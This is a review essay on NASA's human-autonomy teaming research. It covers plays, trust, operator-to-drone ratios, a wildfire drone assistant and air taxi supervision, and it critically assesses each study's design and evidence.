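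This supports Brandt and colleagues' argument that operators who assign the tasks will know who is doing what. The link is direct because comprehension included knowing which tasks the software had been doing, and people tend to remember a switch they pressed themselves. A smaller drawback was that the aviators were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the displays when they controlled the handoffs (0.56 against 0.64).

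Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust, although their trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. The conclusion depends largely on eye tracking, which showed that aviators spent less time watching jobs that the software was doing, most clearly the fuel task. The software did most jobs at about an 80% level, so looking away could reflect sensible trust or complacency. The researchers call this calibrated trust, but they never varied the software's reliability, so they couldn't test whether aviators would watch it more closely when it got worse.

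The voluntary condition also differed from NASA's principle because software estimated the aviator's workload and suggested when to hand over a job. NASA wanted to minimize this kind of guessing about the operator. The experiment suggests that such guesses do little harm if the person can refuse the suggestion. This is also a reason for caution about the "Auto" setting that Shively later proposed, in which the software acts first and informs the operator afterwards.

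*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports a second test, with two teams of 14 soldiers. Each team carried out ten simulated combat missions with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half of the missions, the software flagged moments when switching tasks or calling a play might help, and the soldiers could reassign tasks among themselves. For example, a soldier driving one robotic vehicle could switch to keeping watch for another.

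The researchers combined speed and workload into a single score:

efficiency = standardized performance − standardized workload

Standardizing converts each measure into standard deviations from its average. A team with average workload that finished one standard deviation faster than average would score 1. If its members' workload were instead one standard deviation above average, the team would score 0.

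Efficiency was significantly higher with the cues and flexible tasks (β = .54, p < .001). Most of the gain came from the team whose members knew each other less well. Its efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team's rose from −0.27 to −0.07. People who have worked together for a while may already know when a colleague needs help, so a cue from the software may add little.

The statistics make this look more certain than it is. Everyone on a team shared the same mission time, so there were only 20 independent measurements of performance. The analysis accounted for repeated scores from the same soldier, but apparently not for 14 soldiers sharing one result. The score also measured only how quickly teams finished, not whether they made better decisions.

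Commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners. Their role is the closest to that of NASA's ground-station operator, because they monitored everyone else and directed the team by calling plays. Plays were a normal part of their job, so the experiment tested the cues and the flexible tasks but not the plays. The experiment gives NASA's principle some support for teams that divide physical tasks, but little for a supervisor choosing between airports.

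Plays have been tested more directly in the cockpit. In 2021, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa asked twenty pilots to evaluate an interface for single-pilot flights that let them call a play and modify it while working with an automated teammate. The pilots preferred it for collaboration, and from interviews with them the researchers concluded that human-like communication is critical for decisions. In a companion paper on requirements, *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations* (2021), they argue that software replacing many of a second pilot's functions would have to be treated more like a crew member. This work agrees with what NASA's pilots said they liked, but it is only partly independent because Matessa also worked on NASA's cockpit simulation. The pilots' preference for the interface also doesn't establish that it led to better decisions.

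### Trust in flight and support for smaller crews

Simulator studies usually measure trust once, after a run. Tests of a real aircraft suggest that a single measurement misses a lot. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests in which software taxied, took off, flew and landed a small two-seat aeroplane. Three engineers and two pilots from the tests later watched the recordings and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

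Pilots needed little trust in the software while taxiing and the most while landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnected the software. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the software flew more precisely than the pilot. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste, so taking over doesn't always mean that a pilot doubts the software's safety. These are the recollections of five people who had worked on the tests, so they are weak evidence about trust in general, but they are a good reason not to rely only on a single average rating.

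Trust in automation also has a limited connection with whether pilots would accept a smaller crew. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots. Those who trusted automation more were more willing to accept reduced crews (r = .32, p < .001), but trust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. The correlation doesn't show that raising trust would raise acceptance.

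About 81% of the pilots rejected reduced crews. Some would consider leaving one pilot alone during cruise if the automation were highly reliable and its behaviour transparent, as NASA was trying to make it. Many described automation as a valuable support tool that could not replace a second pilot. So the airline pilots in NASA's cockpit simulation could want the planner on their next flight and still object to flying without a second pilot.

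## Later NASA systems built on the principles

The argument over the second pilot doesn't apply to drones and pilotless air taxis, because nobody on board flies them. But they make business sense only if each person on the ground can supervise several, which raises the same problem as NASA's original ground station did. In the 2021 talk that gave the longer list of principles, Shively said the group was applying them not only to airliners but also to control of several vehicles at once, busy landing sites for air taxis, and wildfires.

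### From nine drones to a hundred

In 2020 the group began working with Uber on a ground station for food delivery by drone, in which a few operators would share a larger number of aircraft. Shively and Sadler (2020), in *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, treat the number of aircraft a crew can handle as a function of three things. Neglect time is how long a drone can fly without attention, and service time is how long an operator needs to deal with it. The third is how the demands are spread over time. Robotics researchers often use a simple approximation based on the first two:

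number of vehicles = (neglect time / service time) + 1

If each drone can fly alone for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of attention (its service time), one operator can handle six, as long as they need attention at different times. If the authorities close some airspace and four drones need new routes at once, the last one waits six minutes. Shively and Sadler expected working agreements and better automation to lengthen neglect time, plays to shorten service time, and timeline displays to help when several drones need attention at once.

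In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, Smith, Sadler and colleagues (2021) gathered the first evidence from user feedback. They showed ten experienced pilots slides of one operator supervising nine drones over San Diego. The slides covered a normal delivery run, a battery failure, a sudden airspace closure, and a battery failure and closure together. On average, the pilots thought one operator could manage 13 aircraft, but their answers ranged from 5 to 20.

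The pilots also filled in Shively's questionnaire on meaningful human control. On its seven-point scale, the median rating was 6 for having enough time and for manageable workload, but 5 for having the necessary information. The first two ratings mean little, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because the pilots went through the slides at a leisurely pace and controlled nothing. One pilot gave a good practical reason for caring about control, legal liability: "if I'm unable to affect the outcome, then I have no meaningful control."

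Scheff (2021) interviewed aviation experts for *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* after they had supervised 12 simulated drones and then 100. The experts were confident they could handle the problems in both scenarios without help. They used the map to follow individual aircraft when there were 12 drones, but with 100 they mostly ignored the aircraft that were flying normally and reacted to exceptions. That approach is sensible, but an operator who uses it will probably miss any problem the software doesn't flag.

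The group then ran a controlled test, which Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) report in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*. Pilots had to reroute several delivery drones around newly closed airspace, either manually or with automated support. Because of the pandemic, they worked from home and spoke their commands to a researcher, who operated the ground station. With the support, pilots responded faster, their new routes were more efficient, and they reported significantly lower workload.

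This is better evidence of reduced workload than the airliner simulations produced, and it includes one measure of decision quality, route efficiency. The support did not significantly affect whether drones avoided the closed airspace, because pilots nearly always managed that without it. The features on the airliner ground station gave operators more to read before they chose an airport, whereas the rerouting support took over part of the job. The lower workload is therefore evidence for automating that part, but little evidence for or against explanation or negotiation.

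While planning the test, Shively and Sadler asked whether measuring trust properly would require the automation to fail or give poor advice. The 2022 abstract reports no result on either.

### An assistant for mapping wildfires

The group's most complete later prototype is a teaming assistant for wildland firefighting. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it. The paper's co-authors include Lachter, Brandt, Battiste and Sadler, who had all worked on the airliner studies.

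One operator supervised four small drones, which flew back and forth over a fire to map its progress and the lines bulldozers had cleared to contain it. One screen showed a map and the other a timeline of the mission. The operator could call three plays. "Return to Base" brought drones home, "Emergency Land" put them down at a site chosen in advance, and "Reconfigure Asset" assigned one drone's unfinished route to another.

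The assistant added a mission risk score from 0 to 100, which was green below 50, yellow from 50 and red from 80. A small graph showed how the score had changed over the past four minutes. When the score changed, the assistant sent a chat message, and the operator could type "why" or hover over the score to see the cause. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and preselected it for the affected drones. The operator could execute it, modify it or choose another.

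If a drone's battery starts to drain too fast, for example, the score rises into yellow and the assistant recommends Return to Base for that drone. The operator types "why", reads about the battery, and executes the play. The assistant then recommends giving the rest of the route to another drone.

All three standard principles appear in this exchange. The score and the reasons provide transparency, the chat provides two-way communication, and nothing happens until the operator executes a play. The communication is limited, though, because the operator can ask for reasons but can't tell the assistant that they are wrong.

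The score also combines very different risks. Dulchinos and colleagues define a successful mission as one with no deaths or injuries, no lost aircraft, completion on time and an acceptable workload. A score of 60 could therefore reflect the risk of a drone falling on a fire crew or the risk of a late map. The group had replaced most of the airliner planner's raw scores because those scores misled pilots, so its prominent use of a single number here is odd.

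#### What ten pilots noticed

Ten certified drone pilots each flew four 15-minute missions, two with the assistant and two without. In each pair, one drone's battery drained too fast during one mission, and a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones during the other. The researchers had decided in advance which plays would solve each problem.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
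|---|---|---|
| Executed a play for the battery problem | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Executed both plays needed for the battery problem | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Executed a play for the weather problem | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average workload rating | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Average situation awareness rating (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Average trust rating (1–5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |

The ratings did not differ significantly, but pilots' actions differed substantially with and without the assistant. In the battery missions, eight pilots acted only with the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant had made no difference, the probability of such a lopsided split would be below 1%. The equivalent figure for the weather is about 6%.

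Dulchinos and colleagues understate this result. Their abstract lists performance among the measures with no significant difference, although the paper gives only descriptive statistics for it. They emphasize that pilots generally responded faster with the assistant, averaging 34 seconds to execute a play for the weather, compared with 67 seconds without it. But the 67-second average covers only the five pilots who responded and excludes the five who did not, so the difference between the averages understates the benefit.

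The same figures cast doubt on the questionnaire results. Most pilots without the assistant failed to notice that a drone was losing power, yet they rated their situation awareness about as highly as when they had the assistant. The scale, SART, had also shown no differences in the airliner cockpit, and Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that it may not be sensitive enough. Workload was no higher without the assistant, possibly because pilots who missed a problem did not have to solve it.

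#### Would an alarm have done as well?

Pilots without the assistant had to spot the battery problem on the displays, whereas even the baseline version of NASA's airliner ground station had automatic alerts. The firefighting comparison therefore combines the effect of the alert with the effects of the recommended play and its reasons, and the alert could account for most of the difference. A third version with alarms but no assistant would have shown how much the recommended play and its reasons added.

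The pilots' comments fit this interpretation. Six mentioned the value of sharing the monitoring, and one said the assistant's reminder "made sure I didn't miss anything". The paper does not report how often anyone typed "why", but several pilots wanted to see the reasons without having to ask. One complained that the text by the risk score disappeared too quickly to read.

The assistant's task was also easier than it would be in real use, because the researchers scripted its messages and tied changes in the score to real problems. The experiment therefore tested how people use good, timely advice, not whether NASA's software can produce it. A working version would have to detect problems from imperfect data and would sometimes raise false alarms, which lead people to ignore it.

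Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended plays in both missions, and the tenth acted before a recommendation arrived. The advice was always right, as in NASA's main experiment on explanations. The number of correct plays is therefore a fair measure of whether pilots noticed a problem and dealt with it, but it doesn't show whether they would have refused bad advice, such as a recommendation to land every drone because of one faulty battery sensor.

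Pilots liked the assistant, and nine strongly agreed that it was useful for the mission. When they had the assistant, they also agreed more strongly that the ground station gave them enough situation awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.7 versus 4.0 out of 5, p = .045). Dulchinos and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and plan harder missions with more participants.

### Air taxis and their landing sites

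A vertiport is a landing site for aircraft that take off vertically, and NASA calls a group of them a "vertiplex". Dulchinos and colleagues cite a 2021 NASA memorandum by Rorie, Battiste and Shively on the design of teaming concepts for busy vertiports. *High Density Vertiplex* (2024) describes flight tests of prototype software for the aircraft, their ground stations, the surrounding airspace and the vertiports. NASA flew small drones as cheap, low-risk substitutes for air taxis and collected usability data from the operators. The flights showed that the parts can work together. Usability data can reveal a confusing display, but finding out how the teaming features affect operators' decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without them.

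Such flights can show less about supervising several aircraft than they seem to. Aerospace America reports that in a separate project at NASA's Langley Research Center, researchers flew five drones at the same time, but each supervisor monitored only one. The researchers later tested supervision of several aircraft in simulation.

More recently, NASA has worked with Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary that is developing a pilotless air taxi. In a simulation that Wisk (2026) announced in July, one ground supervisor oversaw three aircraft flying between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, while air traffic controllers handled them alongside ordinary traffic. The scenarios included emergencies, and the teams measured workload, situation awareness and how quickly people responded to messages.

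Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, but its announcement gives no results for any of these measures, so the simulation is best treated as a demonstration until they appear. Three aircraft is also far fewer than the 30 on NASA's airliner ground station, although each of those had a pilot on board. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists growing demand for cargo flights, cost and pilot supply among NASA's reasons for studying remote supervision.

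Talking to controllers may limit these ratios more than flying does. DRONELIFE (2026), in an article on a NASA-sponsored working group on multi-aircraft operations, reports that communication demands drive operators' workload more than the number of drones does. If so, a planner that explains itself well won't help much when an operator has to answer radio calls for three pilotless aircraft at once.

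### Which features survived

The firefighting assistant is the best place to see what became of the airliner features, because its designers say they followed the same principles.

| Airliner ground station | Firefighting assistant |
|---|---|
| Thirteen plays for scripted events | Three plays, which the operator can modify |
| Ranked list of airports | One recommended play at a time, already selected |
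| Reasons on the display | Reasons on request |
| Table comparing the options | No equivalent |
| Sliders for the planner's priorities | No equivalent |

Plays have lasted best, and they predate the airliner work. Shively and Sadler present results from an earlier simulation in which operators of military drones attacked targets. With individual tools, an operator had to aim a laser, send coordinates, switch to another drone and arm a missile before firing. With a play, the operator selected "Prosecute Target" and fired. Operators using plays reacted faster, had a lower workload and did better on a second task. These results are good evidence that plays save steps, but they don't show that people choose better plans with them.

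Losing the sliders matters less with three plays than with dozens of airports, but operators' priorities can still differ from the designers'. A fire crew might need the map so urgently that finishing it is worth risking a drone. The operator can ignore a recommendation to bring the drone home, but cannot tell the assistant that losing a drone is acceptable on this mission. The risk score would presumably stay high and become less useful for spotting other problems.

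A language model could accept that kind of instruction in ordinary speech. The firefighting assistant's chat window looks like a step toward this, but its messages were scripted. The group does not appear to have published an assistant based on a language model. NASA's *Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Laboratory* page lists collision avoidance and the work with Wisk as current research, and the group's recent publications concern operations and staffing. *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a study of one pilot supervising several drones in a rescue mission after a hurricane. *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025) discusses the people who would operate small drones. So nobody at NASA seems to have tested whether the principles work for software that can hold a conversation, or whether the group's early warning about neural networks still applies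 to it.
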